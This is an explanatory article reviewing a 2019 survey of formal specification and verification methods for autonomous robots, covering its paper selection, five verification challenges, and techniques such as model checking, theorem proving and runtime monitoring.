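# The 2019 survey of formal specification and verification for autonomous robots by Luckcuck and colleagues

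## What the survey is and how its papers were chosen

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys research from 2007 to 2018 on formal methods for robots. Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying software systems and checking them against their specifications. In the papers it covers, researchers most often described a robot as a set of states with possible steps between them, wrote its requirements in a logic that deals with time, and used a program to search every reachable state for a violation. Far fewer built mathematical proofs or checked the robot against a specification while it ran. The survey also identifies five challenges in verifying autonomous robots, including unpredictable surroundings and robots that reconfigure themselves. It lists several gaps in the field: tools that cannot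 exchange models, little guidance on which method to choose, and a weak link between a verified model and the code that runs on the robot.

### Specification, verification and the limits of testing

A formal specification describes a system, or a property it must have, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. "The robot should look after its battery" is ambiguous. An engineer can instead write G(low battery → F docked), which means that whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches its dock. G means "always" and F means "eventually". This notation belongs to temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about time. The formula also makes an omission easy to spot. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that docks a year later still satisfies the formula, and an engineer who cares about the delay needs a version of the logic that includes clocks.

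Formal verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that a system or a model of it satisfies its specification. In model checking, a program automatically explores every reachable state of a model to check whether a property holds. In theorem proving, a person uses software to build a formal proof of the property. Model checking requires less expertise than theorem proving, but a model can have too many states to fit in the computer's memory. Theorem proving also produces a proof that can serve as evidence for a regulator.

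Engineers more commonly gain confidence in a robot by testing it in the field or in simulation, which is enough for many products. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that it is not enough for autonomous robots, because these depend on complicated decision-making software and are increasingly used where a mistake could hurt someone. They grant that simulation is useful, particularly for rehearsing rare situations. But tests and simulations examine only part of what a program can do. A controller that depends on 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>20</sup> possible states, a little over a million, so a test campaign that visits ten thousand of them covers less than 1 per cent. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Luckcuck and Farrell co-wrote, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark: "Testing shows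 the presence, not the absence of bugs". Field tests are also slow and can endanger bystanders and the robot.

Formal verification covers only the model that the engineer wrote down. If the model leaves out slippery floors, the proof gives no assurance about them. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore do not propose to replace testing. They consider field tests and simulation useful and formal verification crucial alongside them, especially early in development, when trying the control software on a real machine is impossible or dangerous.

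### Authors, funding and earlier surveys

Matt Luckcuck, Marie Farrell, Louise Dennis, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher worked in the computer science department of the University of Liverpool when they wrote the survey. Luckcuck and Farrell contributed equally. They posted a first version online in June 2018. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* received the manuscript in September 2018, accepted a revised version in July 2019 and published the 41-page survey in September 2019.

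Three British research hubs for robots in dangerous places supported the work. RAIN, under the University of Manchester, received £12 million for nuclear tasks such as decommissioning and waste management, according to the university's *Manchester leading the way in robotics and AI for nuclear industry* (2017). The University of Liverpool's *Major funding to develop robots for extreme environments* describes the other two hubs. FAIR-SPACE, under the University of Surrey, covers robots for space, and ORCA, under Heriot-Watt University, covers robots for assessing and repairing offshore wind turbines, oil rigs and pipelines.

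Verification is more pressing when robots do hazardous work. An operator sends a robot into a contaminated building because a person cannot safely go there, so nobody is beside it to press a stop button, and engineers can seldom test it there beforehand. Nuclear and aerospace regulators also want evidence before they certify a system. Luckcuck and colleagues report that developers of autonomous robots often supply too little evidence or supply it in the wrong form.

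Luckcuck and colleagues knew of no recent survey on formal methods for autonomous robots in general, though narrower surveys existed. In 2012, Danny Weyns and colleagues reviewed formal methods for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure, but many robots do not adapt. In 2004, Christopher Rouff and colleagues compared formalisms (mathematical languages for specifying systems or properties) for intelligent swarms and concluded that no single one suited the whole range of problems that swarms pose. A survey of safety-critical robotics set out seven areas for work on robots that operate safely near people, including formal verification, hazard monitoring and models of human-robot interaction. Luckcuck and colleagues focused entirely on formal methods and included any type of autonomous robot.

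### Questions and scope

Luckcuck and colleagues asked three research questions. The first was what the challenges are in formally specifying and verifying the behaviour of autonomous robots. The second was which formalisms, tools and approaches researchers currently use to address those challenges. The third was what limits those methods have and whether anyone is developing solutions.

Luckcuck and colleagues define an autonomous robotic system as a machine that uses AI, has a physical presence and interacts with the real world. This excludes purely software-based systems. They also leave out mechanics, materials and physics because they were interested in the software that controls the machine, and mainly in its functional behaviour, meaning whether it is safe, secure, reliable or efficient.

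Luckcuck and colleagues included robots under human control, robots whose behaviour adapts to their surroundings, and fully autonomous robots that can ignore a stimulus and make their own decisions. This range fits a little awkwardly with their own description of an autonomous system as one that decides independently of human interaction, which may be why they keep putting the word "autonomous" in brackets. They included people as operators and as those whom a robot affects, but did not model human behaviour in detail, which they considered beyond the capabilities of formal methods at the time.

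The survey's most consequential limit is that it covers differential equations, the usual mathematics of continuous motion, only within hybrid methods, which combine continuous motion with a program's discrete decisions. This limit is defensible for a survey of software methods, but it excludes even a control engineer's rigorous proof that a drone settles into stable flight if the proof rests on differential equations alone.

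In practice, Luckcuck and colleagues interpreted "robot" broadly. The papers they selected cover a robotic assistant in a house, pilotless aircraft, surgical robots, football-playing robots, planetary-style rovers and foraging swarms, but also a network of traffic-monitoring cameras, a flight computer and a smart home for assisted living. Four of the papers have no case study.

### From 156 papers to 63

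On 21 May 2018, Luckcuck and colleagues searched Google Scholar for three phrases, each ending in "(autonomous) robotic systems". The first began with "formal modeling of", the second with "formal specification of" and the third with "formal verification of". The researchers read the first five pages of results and discarded the obviously irrelevant papers. They then examined the remaining 156 more closely and judged 63 of them, or 40 per cent, to be in scope. These formed the core set for their analysis.

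Luckcuck and colleagues then followed references outward from the core set, a practice known as snowballing, and discussed what they found in the running text. They meant to keep these additional papers out of the counts, so that the numbers would reflect the search alone. Some of the work they discuss at most length is not among the 63 papers in the core set. One example is RoboChart, a graphical notation for designing robot software, with a translation into a formal language, which they present as a model of how to combine methods. Another is the formalisation of German overtaking rules, which they call a notable example of theorem proving.

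The table of verification tools is supposed to cover only the core set of 63 papers, but it includes two that are missing from the survey's list of that set. Both used MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several interacting agents. Removing them lowers the count for MCMAS from three to one but barely changes the totals.

Luckcuck and colleagues broadly followed published guidelines for systematic reviews, in which researchers fix their questions, scope and search terms and then list what they find. They departed from the usual form by snowballing and by explaining the methods at length to teach newcomers to the field. These explanations depend much less on the search than the list of papers does.

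### How far the sample can be trusted

Luckcuck and colleagues name three threats to the validity of their work, including researcher bias. To counter this bias, they stated the scope and questions at the outset and had two researchers analyse the search results in tandem. They do not report how often the two disagreed, so a reader cannot tell how clear-cut the decisions were. Between the first version of the survey and the published one, they raised the number of papers in scope from 41 to 63, with the same search date and the same 156 candidates, which hints that many decisions were not clear-cut.

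Another threat is the date limit, which excludes papers from before 2007. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) gives the range as 2007 to 2018 inclusive, but a search in May 2018 could not find papers published later that year.

The authors also admit that they depended on Google Scholar's ranking. This is probably the most serious of the three problems, because they stopped after five pages and so saw only the highest-ranked papers. Nobody outside Google can fully reconstruct that ranking, and it changes, so another team searching for the same phrases today would get a different list. The choice of phrases narrowed the results further, since a paper about model checking a drone may contain neither "formal verification" nor "robotic system" and could easily rank below the fifth page or not appear at all.

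Luckcuck and colleagues offer snowballing as a remedy for both the date limit and the ranking. It helps the discussion, which draws on older and otherwise missed work. But they deliberately left the snowballed papers out of the counts, so any bias in the search remains in the tables.

One advantage of the narrow search is that none of its three phrases names a particular verification method, so the 2019 tallies avoid a distortion that may affect those of Azaiez and colleagues. They searched three databases with a much longer list of terms and kept 181 papers. Their query included "model checking", "theorem proving" and "runtime verification", and they concede that this may have inflated the counts for those approaches relative to others.

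A core set of 63 papers is enough to establish large differences. If about half the papers use one method and a handful use another, a somewhat different search would be unlikely to reverse the order. Small counts are less reliable. If three of the 63 papers use a method, its true share of the field could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent, even if the papers were a random sample, which they are not. A difference of one or two papers is therefore too small a basis for ranking two methods, and an empty cell in a table does not prove that nobody has tried something.

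The counts measure what researchers published, not what robot manufacturers do in-house or how often verification caught a fault that testing had missed. In their conclusion, Luckcuck and colleagues call the formalisms and approaches they identified "best-practice", but a tally of papers can only show that a method is common. A method can be common because it is easy to learn or explain, and they suggest both reasons for the popularity of model checking.

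## Why autonomous robots are hard to verify: the survey's five challenges

Luckcuck and colleagues answered their first research question by sorting the difficulties they found in the literature into two groups. The two external challenges arise for any autonomous robot, whatever its internal design: modelling the robot's surroundings, and producing evidence that will satisfy a regulator or the public. The three internal challenges come from how engineers build the robot. They are software agents that make decisions, several robots working together, and robots that change their own behaviour or structure. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that there may be other challenges. They do not list machine-learned components as a separate challenge, though they call them notoriously difficult to verify.

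### Modelling the physical environment

A robot has only partial information about its surroundings. Its sensors have blind spots and can interfere with one another, its motors wear out, and the people around it do things that nobody planned for. Whoever verifies the robot must either model all of this or leave some of it out. Either way, the model will differ from the real world, so results obtained with it may not hold there. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap. Luckcuck and colleagues found agreement among researchers that modelling the environment is important but only limited attention to it, which they attribute to the complexity of the task. The work they found takes five main approaches.

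| Response | What the engineer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the environment | Models only the robot's decision-making | A sensible decision can still end badly in the real world |
| Assume that it is static and known | Supplies a fixed map before deployment | People move about, and a robot sent to map a building has no map to start from |
| Reduce sensor data to true-or-false statements | Adds software that turns readings into statements such as "the path is clear" | The verification takes these statements as accurate, and often still assumes a static world |
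| Model it probabilistically | Gives each event a probability, such as a person entering the room | The check covers only events that the engineer thought to include |
| Monitor it | Adds a program that watches for unsafe situations while the robot runs | Somebody has to identify the unsafe situations in advance |

Probabilistic models come closest to representing the world's uncertainty, but their probabilities have to be estimated. Hoffmann and colleagues, who verified a pilotless aircraft that searches for objects and carries them to a drop-off point, ran small simulations to estimate them. Any error in those simulations passes into the verified result.

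A more ambitious approach is to model the robot's physical motion together with its software. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer (2013), in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, did this for a wheeled robot that uses the dynamic window algorithm, a common method of steering around obstacles. They first had to define "safe", since no robot can prevent a person from walking into it. Their basic definition, passive safety, requires the robot to be stationary in any collision. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave moving obstacles enough room to stop.

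For passive safety, the robot may choose a new path only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) + V(ε + (v + Aε)/b).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration, ε the longest time between two decisions, and V the top speed of any obstacle. The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake from its current speed. The second allows for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates at full power until its next decision and must then brake from a higher speed. The third is the distance an obstacle can cover in the meantime. If the test fails, the robot brakes along its existing path, which is already known to be safe.

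A robot travelling at 1 m/s needs 0.41 metres of clearance from a wall, but 1.38 metres from people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, if it accelerates at up to 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The proof covers every value of these quantities, so an engineer can insert the figures for a particular machine. Mitsch and colleagues built the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera carried out 85 per cent of the steps automatically. The researchers supplied the key invariants, which are statements that stay true throughout the robot's motion, and helped with some of the arithmetic.

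The guarantee holds only if the figures are right. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, the necessary clearance from a walking person rises from 1.38 to 2.51 metres, and a robot that still uses the old figure has no guarantee. The 2013 proofs can allow for reduced braking and for errors in the robot's estimate of its position, but only if the engineer knows how large each can be. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, extended the work to robots that cannot see in every direction. They also proved that the robot can make progress, since a robot could meet the safety requirements by never moving. These proofs also need assumptions about other people's behaviour. For example, the robot is guaranteed to get through an intersection only if nobody blocks the intersection permanently.

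A proof covers only its model, so in the later work Mitsch and colleagues also derived monitors from their verified models. These monitors check whether the robot's behaviour still matches the model while it runs.

The Simplex design applies a similar idea to control software that nobody has verified. An advanced, unverified controller normally drives the robot, and a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified one when it detects that the advanced controller is about to break a safety rule. For the robot in the example above, the module would have to hand over to braking by the time a person was 1.38 metres away. This lets engineers use navigation algorithms that are too complicated to verify, but the safety assurance then depends entirely on the module detecting danger in time, with the same imperfect sensors. A very cautious module will detect danger in time but will also keep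 interrupting the robot's work. Luckcuck and colleagues raise this trade-off between safety and usefulness for robots in general.

Luckcuck and colleagues report that a crude simulation failed to reproduce only one of 33 bugs that had occurred in a field test, and they suggest that crude formal models might do similarly well. The study they cite, *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?* (Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues, 2017), supports a weaker claim. The team collected the bugs by reading through fewer than 400 recorded changes to the navigation software of Mana, an outdoor robot. They reproduced 11 of them in a basic simulator that had no inertia, no slippery ground and no forces between wheels and soil. They judged another 21 to be reproducible in theory, including ten memory leaks, four faults in a turning function that no longer existed and three that affected data from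 a sensor the simulator lacked. The one bug they ruled out involved mechanical vibration when the robot turned on the spot.

Later studies support the broader point about simulation. In 2020, Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues compared simulated tests of a farm robot with the manufacturer's field tests. Despite its simplified physics, the simulation revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one that caused the majority of failures. It also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed, though it could produce failures that would never happen in reality. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a program that searches for difficult obstacle courses for a four-legged inspection robot. The program uncovered failures that manual testing often missed. However, these studies ran the robot's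 real software in a virtual world. A formal model usually simplifies the software as well, so it is still a guess that crude formal models would catch as much.

### Evidence for certification and public trust

In aviation and the nuclear industry, even a perfect proof has to persuade a certification body, which sets the standard of evidence. Aviation rules assume that a competent crew is in control of the aircraft. If software replaces the crew, the regulator has to assess the software's decisions as well as the airframe. Regulators were still developing the requirements for pilotless aircraft when Luckcuck and colleagues wrote the survey.

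Robots for homes and care settings, by contrast, face no strong certification requirements, so manufacturers have no official standard for how much evidence is enough. They have to win the trust of the people who will live with the robot, who want to know that it won't do anything dangerous, unexpected or unfriendly. Driverless cars have a regulator in each territory but also need public trust. In an opinion survey in Britain, the United States and Australia, most respondents had high expectations of these cars but were also very concerned about their safety and security.

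Webster and colleagues, including Michael Fisher, one of the survey's authors, tried to produce evidence that an aviation regulator might recognise. They asked whether the software flying a pilotless aircraft follows the rules of the air as a human pilot would. The decision-making part of their aircraft was an agent program, a type of software that the next part of this section explains. They wrote air safety rules in temporal logic, extended so that a formula could refer to what the agent believes. A simplified rule of this kind is

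G(B(collision course) → F(turn right)),

which means that whenever the agent believes it is on a collision course, it eventually turns right. A model checker then explored the agent's possible choices to see whether any of them broke a rule. Webster and colleagues also connected the verified agent to a flight simulator, so that people could watch the scenarios play out.

This is a sensible way to divide the problem, since pilots also have to show that they know the rules. But the B in the formula refers to what the agent believes. If the radar misses another aircraft, the agent never forms the belief, the formula stays true, and the two aircraft may still collide. The check gives evidence about the agent's decisions, so the regulator needs separate evidence about the sensors, the engines and everything else. Certification often requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a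 system is safe in a given context. Denney and Pai developed a method for generating safety cases automatically for another pilotless aircraft, the Swift, but generating them is difficult because the argument has to cover the physical design and maintenance as well as the software.

Clare Dixon and colleagues modelled the safety rules of a home robotic assistant and checked whether the rules were enough to keep a person safe in a sensor-equipped house in Britain. An extension replaced the occupant's assumed behaviour with data from a person who had lived in the house for several days. This makes the environment model more believable, but one person's habits over a few days are a poor guide to a household with a toddler or a dog.

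### Agents that make decisions

The first internal challenge concerns the component that decides what the robot does. In much of the literature Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed, this component is a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are the statements about the world that it currently treats as true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with conditions for its use. When new information arrives from the sensors, the agent updates its beliefs, then selects a plan that suits its goals and current beliefs and carries it out. For example, an aircraft agent with the goal of reaching an airfield might come to believe that fuel is low and adopt a plan to land sooner.

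An agent of this kind keeps a usable record of its reasons. After an incident, an investigator can see which beliefs and goals led the agent to choose a plan, and compare that choice with what a qualified person would have done. Luckcuck and colleagues consider this transparency crucial for certification and public trust. They link it to a proposed "ethical black box" that records a robot's sensor input and internal state, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft.

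Keeping the decisions in one component also makes them easier to verify. A program model checker can examine the agent program directly, so the engineer doesn't have to write a separate model that might not match it. The same approach extends to choices where every option is bad, which much of the work on ethical robots ignores. For agents written in the ETHAN language, a model checker can verify that whenever the agent chooses a plan, all the other available plans are ethically worse. People still have to supply the ethical principles used to rank the plans.

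Robots that use agents still need other methods. When researchers verified an agent that drives a car in a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling close together, they used an agent model checker for decisions about joining and leaving, but needed a second tool for timing. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, adds that engineers must write out the agent's knowledge as statements and rules. This takes effort and works badly for problems that are hard to express in rules, such as recognising objects in a camera image. So even when an agent's reasons for a decision are clear, they may depend on beliefs from a component whose output cannot be explained.

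Agents fit a little oddly in a list of challenges, because Luckcuck and colleagues mostly present them as a help with verification. The difficulty is that the robot makes its own decisions, whatever kind of software it uses to make them. Luckcuck puts this better in the later paper, where he names checking that a system's executive decisions are correct as arguably the most important internal challenge.

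### Swarms and teams

Using several robots adds a further difficulty, because engineers have to verify the behaviour of each robot and of the group. Luckcuck and colleagues distinguish swarms, whose robots all behave in the same way, from teams, whose robots may behave differently. A swarm usually consists of many fairly simple machines without a central controller. A search-and-rescue team might combine an aircraft that surveys the area, a wheeled robot that carries equipment and a tracked robot that moves rubble. Some groups fit neither category. For example, three identical robots that carry an object together are too few to count as a swarm but are not a mixed team.

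A property proved for a swarm of n robots may not hold for n + 1. For example, two robots that share two charging points can always find a free one, but if a third robot joins them, one may have to wait, perhaps until its battery is flat. Checking every possible swarm size separately is impossible, and the number of states grows so quickly with each robot that even one large swarm may be too large for a model checker to handle. Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a method for swarms whose size is unknown at design time. They introduce faults into a model and look for the proportion of faulty robots at which the swarm stops satisfying its specification.

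Faults matter because engineers often choose swarms for their resilience, expecting the other robots to carry on if one breaks down. Winfield and Nembrini examined this assumption for a swarm that navigates with the alpha algorithm, in which robots stay together by keeping in wireless contact with their neighbours. They found that a partial failure was more troublesome than a total one. A robot that worked except for its wheels anchored the whole swarm in place, because its neighbours still treated it as part of the group and stayed with it. A robot that fails completely also stops transmitting, so the others can move on. A specification that covers only working and completely broken robots would miss partial failures.

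Teams avoid some of the problems of scale but lose the simplification of having identical members. Each type of robot may need a different verification method, and someone then has to combine the results into a conclusion about the team. In one approach, each robot carries its own specification. When two robots meet, they exchange specifications and check whether both can be satisfied together. This needs no central controller, but it assumes that the robots seldom depend on one another, so it may not suit teams that must cooperate closely.

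### Robots that change themselves

A robot on the seabed or in a damaged reactor has no one nearby to repair it. If a sensor fails or the mission changes, it has to carry on with what it has, perhaps by using a different sensor or a slower way of moving. Luckcuck and colleagues distinguish self-adaptive systems, which continually alter their behaviour in response to their surroundings, from reconfigurable ones, which decide how best to rearrange themselves when circumstances change.

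Many self-adaptive systems run a four-step loop in which they monitor themselves and their environment, analyse whether they need to change, plan the change and execute it. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, including models of the system and its surroundings. In one of the survey's examples, traffic cameras along a stretch of road work separately until a jam forms, then organise themselves into a group to report it, without instructions from a central computer.

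A proof completed before deployment may stop applying to a robot that reconfigures itself, because it covers only the design that the engineer analysed. Suppose the engineer proves that a six-legged robot stays upright, and the robot then loses a leg and switches to a new gait. The proof is still valid for the original design, but it doesn't cover the five-legged robot. The engineer must either verify in advance every configuration the robot could take and every switch between them, or arrange for new checks while the robot is running.

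One team prepared a set of timed models for the different operating modes of small robots that move goods around a mapped area, together with a module that switches between models during operation. The robots execute the models directly, so they carry out the behaviour that the engineers verified. This works, but only for modes that the engineers foresaw. Researchers have also tried giving the robot models that it can check itself at runtime. By then it can measure many quantities that were unknown at design time, which reduces the number of possibilities to explore. But the check has to finish before the robot needs to act, which leaves very little time if, for example, the robot is losing its balance.

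### Where the division blurs

Adaptation is hard to classify as purely external or internal. Luckcuck and colleagues class it as an internal challenge, but they also write that interactions with the environment directly drive the behaviour of adaptive systems. In their conclusion, they acknowledge "a clear link" between reacting to a changing environment and reconfigurable systems.

The classification holds if it is based on what a designer can avoid. Every robot faces a changing environment, but only a robot designed to reconfigure itself must be shown to do so safely. The designer of a factory robot can choose whether to include this ability, but the designer of a robot for a hazardous place has much less choice, since Luckcuck and colleagues consider reconfigurability key to deploying robots there safely.

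Other challenges are also partly external and partly internal. The survey lists sensor blind spots as external, although an engineer can remove some of them by adding another sensor. In a group, each robot is part of the others' environment, so a multi-robot system is an internal challenge for the engineer who designs the group and an external one for each robot in it. Engineers therefore cannot deal with the five challenges one at a time. To verify that a robot reconfigures itself safely, for example, they need to know which changes in its surroundings could trigger this, which requires the environment model that the survey found difficult to build.

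## Which formal languages and verification methods researchers used

Formal verification checks a description of a robot against a statement of what the robot must do. Luckcuck and colleagues separately counted the languages researchers used for the descriptions, the languages they used for the statements, and the approaches they took to checking.

| Language for the system | Papers | Language for the property | Papers | Approach | Papers |
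|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-transition system | 33 | Logic (27 of them temporal) | 32 | Model checking | 32 |
| Logic | 6 | Process algebra | 1 | Software framework | 10 |
| Set-based language | 5 | Other | 8 | Integrated formal methods | 8 |
| Ontology | 4 | | | Theorem proving | 3 |
| Process algebra | 3 | | | Runtime monitoring | 3 |
| Other | 5 | | | | |

A paper can count in several rows. For example, Hilaire and colleagues checked a model of a robot team with both a model checker and a theorem prover, so their paper counts under model checking, theorem proving and integrated formal methods.

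The most common entries in the three columns overlap heavily. Of the 33 papers that describe a robot as a state-transition system (a set of states with possible steps between them), 19 also express properties in temporal logic, seven use another formal language for the property, and seven specify no property. Some of the last seven check only for general faults such as deadlock, in which every part of a system is waiting for another part. State-transition systems, temporal logic and model checking were still the most common in the 2025 follow-up by Azaiez and colleagues, though theorem proving and runtime monitoring were growing.

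### What each language suits

State-transition systems suit robots that switch between distinct modes, such as searching, carrying and charging. Some versions add clocks or probabilities. Correll and Martinoli used probabilities to model robots that gather in clusters as cockroaches do, and concluded that the robots need a minimum speed or sensor range to gather.

Temporal logic suits requirements about the order of events. Dynamic logic suits programs that control continuous motion. It appears in only two papers, one by Mitsch and colleagues with proofs of obstacle avoidance and the other on a surgical robot. A few researchers used other logics. One team described a person's beliefs and intentions in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, so that a robot could predict what the person would do next.

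Set-based languages such as Z describe a system's data as sets and relations. They handle complicated data well but offer few ways to describe behaviour. Five papers specify the system in a set-based language, but none of them also uses one to specify the property being verified. Process algebras describe processes that run at the same time and interact, which suits groups of robots. Few of them cover probability, but Bio-PEPA does, and researchers used it to model a swarm in which three robots have to carry each object.

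Ontologies are formal vocabularies of concepts and relationships from which software can infer new facts. They are suited to describing a robot's surroundings, such as what belongs on a dinner table. Luckcuck and colleagues found little evidence of tools for ontologies. Most of the system descriptions listed as "other" in the survey are agent programs.

### A small example of model checking

To illustrate how the most common combination works, suppose a home robot listens for the smoke alarm and should phone its owner when the alarm sounds. If its battery is low, it charges first.

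| State | Alarm sounding? | Alert sent? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No | No | Waiting, Alarm heard |
| Alarm heard | Yes | No | Phoning, Charging |
| Phoning | Yes | Yes | Waiting |
| Charging | Yes | No | Waiting |

The property is G(alarm → F alert). Read aloud, it is "always, if the alarm is sounding, the robot eventually sends an alert".

A model checker has to consider every state. In Waiting the alarm is silent, so the formula requires nothing. In Phoning the robot is already sending an alert, which is enough because "eventually" includes the present moment. From Alarm heard, the step to Phoning causes no trouble, but the step to Charging does. Charging leads only to Waiting, and the robot can stay in Waiting forever if the alarm never sounds again. The model checker therefore reports a counterexample, a path that breaks the property:

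Waiting → Alarm heard → Charging → Waiting → Waiting → …

The path shows the engineer the fault, which is that the robot goes back to Waiting after it charges, even if it has not phoned anyone. If the engineer changes the model so that Charging leads to Phoning, every alarm produces an alert within two steps and the property holds. The robot could follow infinitely many paths, but the model checker needs to examine only four states and six steps.

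Like the earlier battery formula, this one sets no deadline. Uppaal, a model checker for models with clocks, could check whether the robot phones within 30 seconds. PRISM, which handles probabilities, could calculate how often the robot fails to phone, given the chance that its battery is low.

In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (2014), Webster, Dixon and colleagues modelled Care-O-bot, a "robot butler" in a three-bedroom house with more than 50 sensors. They translated the robot's 31 decision rules into a model of one afternoon in which the occupant might watch television, change rooms or send the robot somewhere. They used the model checker SPIN to verify four properties, including that whenever the robot believes the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually believes it is there.

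Another of the four properties was weaker than the requirement it was based on. The robot is supposed to remind the person to take medicine at 5 pm, but the property requires only that the robot come to believe the medicine is due, so a robot could satisfy it without giving the reminder.

### State explosion

The model of the afternoon in the house had 652,573 states when checked for three of the properties and 746,497 for the other. Each check took about 20 to 30 seconds but needed between 10 and 12 gigabytes of memory, on a laptop with 16. The survey reports about a hundredth of that memory use for the same study, probably because "10<sup>4</sup> MB" lost its superscript in printing. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of states, a model with twice as many would have exceeded the laptop's memory.

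The number of states in a model grows exponentially as engineers add robots, a problem known as state explosion. If each robot has four states, two robots have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, ten have 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576, and twenty have about 1.1 trillion.

If the robots are identical, the engineer can often ignore which robot is in which state and record only how many are in each. Such a model treats "robot 1 is charging and robot 2 is waiting" and the reverse as the same situation. The number of ways to distribute n robots among k states is

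(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!),

which gives 286 for ten robots with four states each, and 1,771 for twenty. Konur, Dixon and Fisher used this technique, a counting abstraction, to check a swarm of foraging robots with PRISM. It discards some information. If one robot is always charging, for instance, the counts do not show whether it is always the same one.

The abstraction fails for mixed teams because their members are not interchangeable. In a team of drones and wheeled robots, an engineer who knows only that one robot is charging cannot tell whether the team can still search from the air. The engineer could count each type separately, which gives five drones and five wheeled robots 56 × 56 = 3,136 joint states. But the reduction shrinks with each additional type, and a team of ten different robots has the full 1,048,576 states again.

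State explosion also limits the use of model checkers to plan a robot's actions. For planning, the model checker looks for a path that completes the task, rather than one that breaks a rule, and the robot follows it. Kloetzer and colleagues used this method to derive movement and communication strategies for a team of robots. Kress-Gazit and colleagues generated controllers for a driverless car from temporal logic, and kept the number of states down by planning only a short distance ahead and then planning again.

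### Theorem proving

A proof can cover systems of any size because it does not list their states. Suppose that any number of robots share c charging points, and a robot may start charging only if a point is free. To prove that no more than c robots ever charge at once, an engineer shows that this is true at the start and that no step can make it false. A robot that starts charging raises the number charging by one, but only when that number was below c, and a robot that stops lowers it. The argument does not depend on how many robots there are, whereas an ordinary model checker needs a fixed number of robots for each run.

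Theorem proving requires expertise because someone has to find the invariant, which is easy for charging points and much harder for a moving vehicle. When a proof attempt fails, the engineer may not know whether the robot is unsafe or the proof needs a different idea, whereas a model checker normally supplies a counterexample. Luckcuck and colleagues believe that theorem proving is rare because its tools are harder to master than those of other approaches.

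Only three papers in the core set use theorem proving. Two of them use dynamic logic, and in the third, Hilaire and colleagues applied a theorem prover to a model of the changing roles that robots play in a team. With so few papers, the survey offers little evidence about how well theorem proving works across different types of robot.

### Runtime monitoring

Runtime monitoring does not require a model of the whole robot. The engineer specifies only the behaviour that matters, and a monitor compares events with that specification while the robot runs. If an event violates the specification, the monitor can record the problem, warn someone or intervene.

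Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) built ROSRV, a monitoring tool for the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is middleware that passes messages between a robot's programs. In ROS, a program that needs to receive messages gets the sender's address from a central program, the Master. ROSRV places its own program in front of the Master and gives out the address of a monitor instead. Messages then pass through the monitor, which can forward, change or drop them. This requires no changes to ROS or the robot's own software.

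Huang and colleagues tried ROSRV on LandShark, a wheeled robot that could shoot itself with its paintball gun. The monitor reads the angle of the gun and records whether it is safe to fire. When a command to fire arrives, the monitor drops it unless the last recorded angle was safe. The initial setting is "unsafe", so the gun can't fire before the monitor has received a reading. With more than ten programs running, the monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages. The researchers warn that the delay could become a problem in larger systems, because all messages pass through one central process.

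Luckcuck and colleagues point out that a monitor is simpler than the robot and therefore often easier to verify. This advantage is limited for ROSRV. The rule about the gun takes a few lines, but its guarantee depends on all the software that carries the messages, so a proof that ROSRV works would need a formal model of ROS itself. The proof would also have to show that ROSRV calls each monitor at the right time and that the automatically generated code matches the specification.

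A monitor can also check only the events that have happened so far. If the smoke alarm in the earlier example has sounded and the robot has not yet phoned, G(alarm → F alert) is not satisfied, but it is not definitely broken either, because the robot could still phone later. RV-BIP, another monitoring tool in the core set, therefore has the verdicts "currently true" and "currently false" as well as "true" and "false". The monitor can report a definite failure only if the engineer sets a deadline, and only after that deadline has passed, while a model checker could have found the faulty path before anyone built the robot.

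### Integrated methods and software frameworks

Because each method covers only part of a robot, researchers also use integrated formal methods, which combine several formal methods, or a formal method with a less formal one. Hilaire and colleagues combined Object-Z, a set-based language, with Statecharts, a graphical notation for states and the transitions between them, so that one model could cover both a robot's data and its behaviour.

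The main difficulty in combining methods is connecting them. If two models describe the same robot differently, their results may not support a conclusion about the real robot. One team translated engineering diagrams of a two-armed industrial robot into a process algebra, but Luckcuck and colleagues report that the translation appears to have been manual and informal. A mistake in the translation would undermine everything the researchers proved afterwards.

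The graphical notation RoboChart reduces this risk because its software, RoboTool, automatically translates the engineer's drawing into a process algebra. RoboTool also generates basic checks, such as checking that the robot cannot deadlock. But engineers who want to edit those checks need to know the process algebra, which many software engineers do not.

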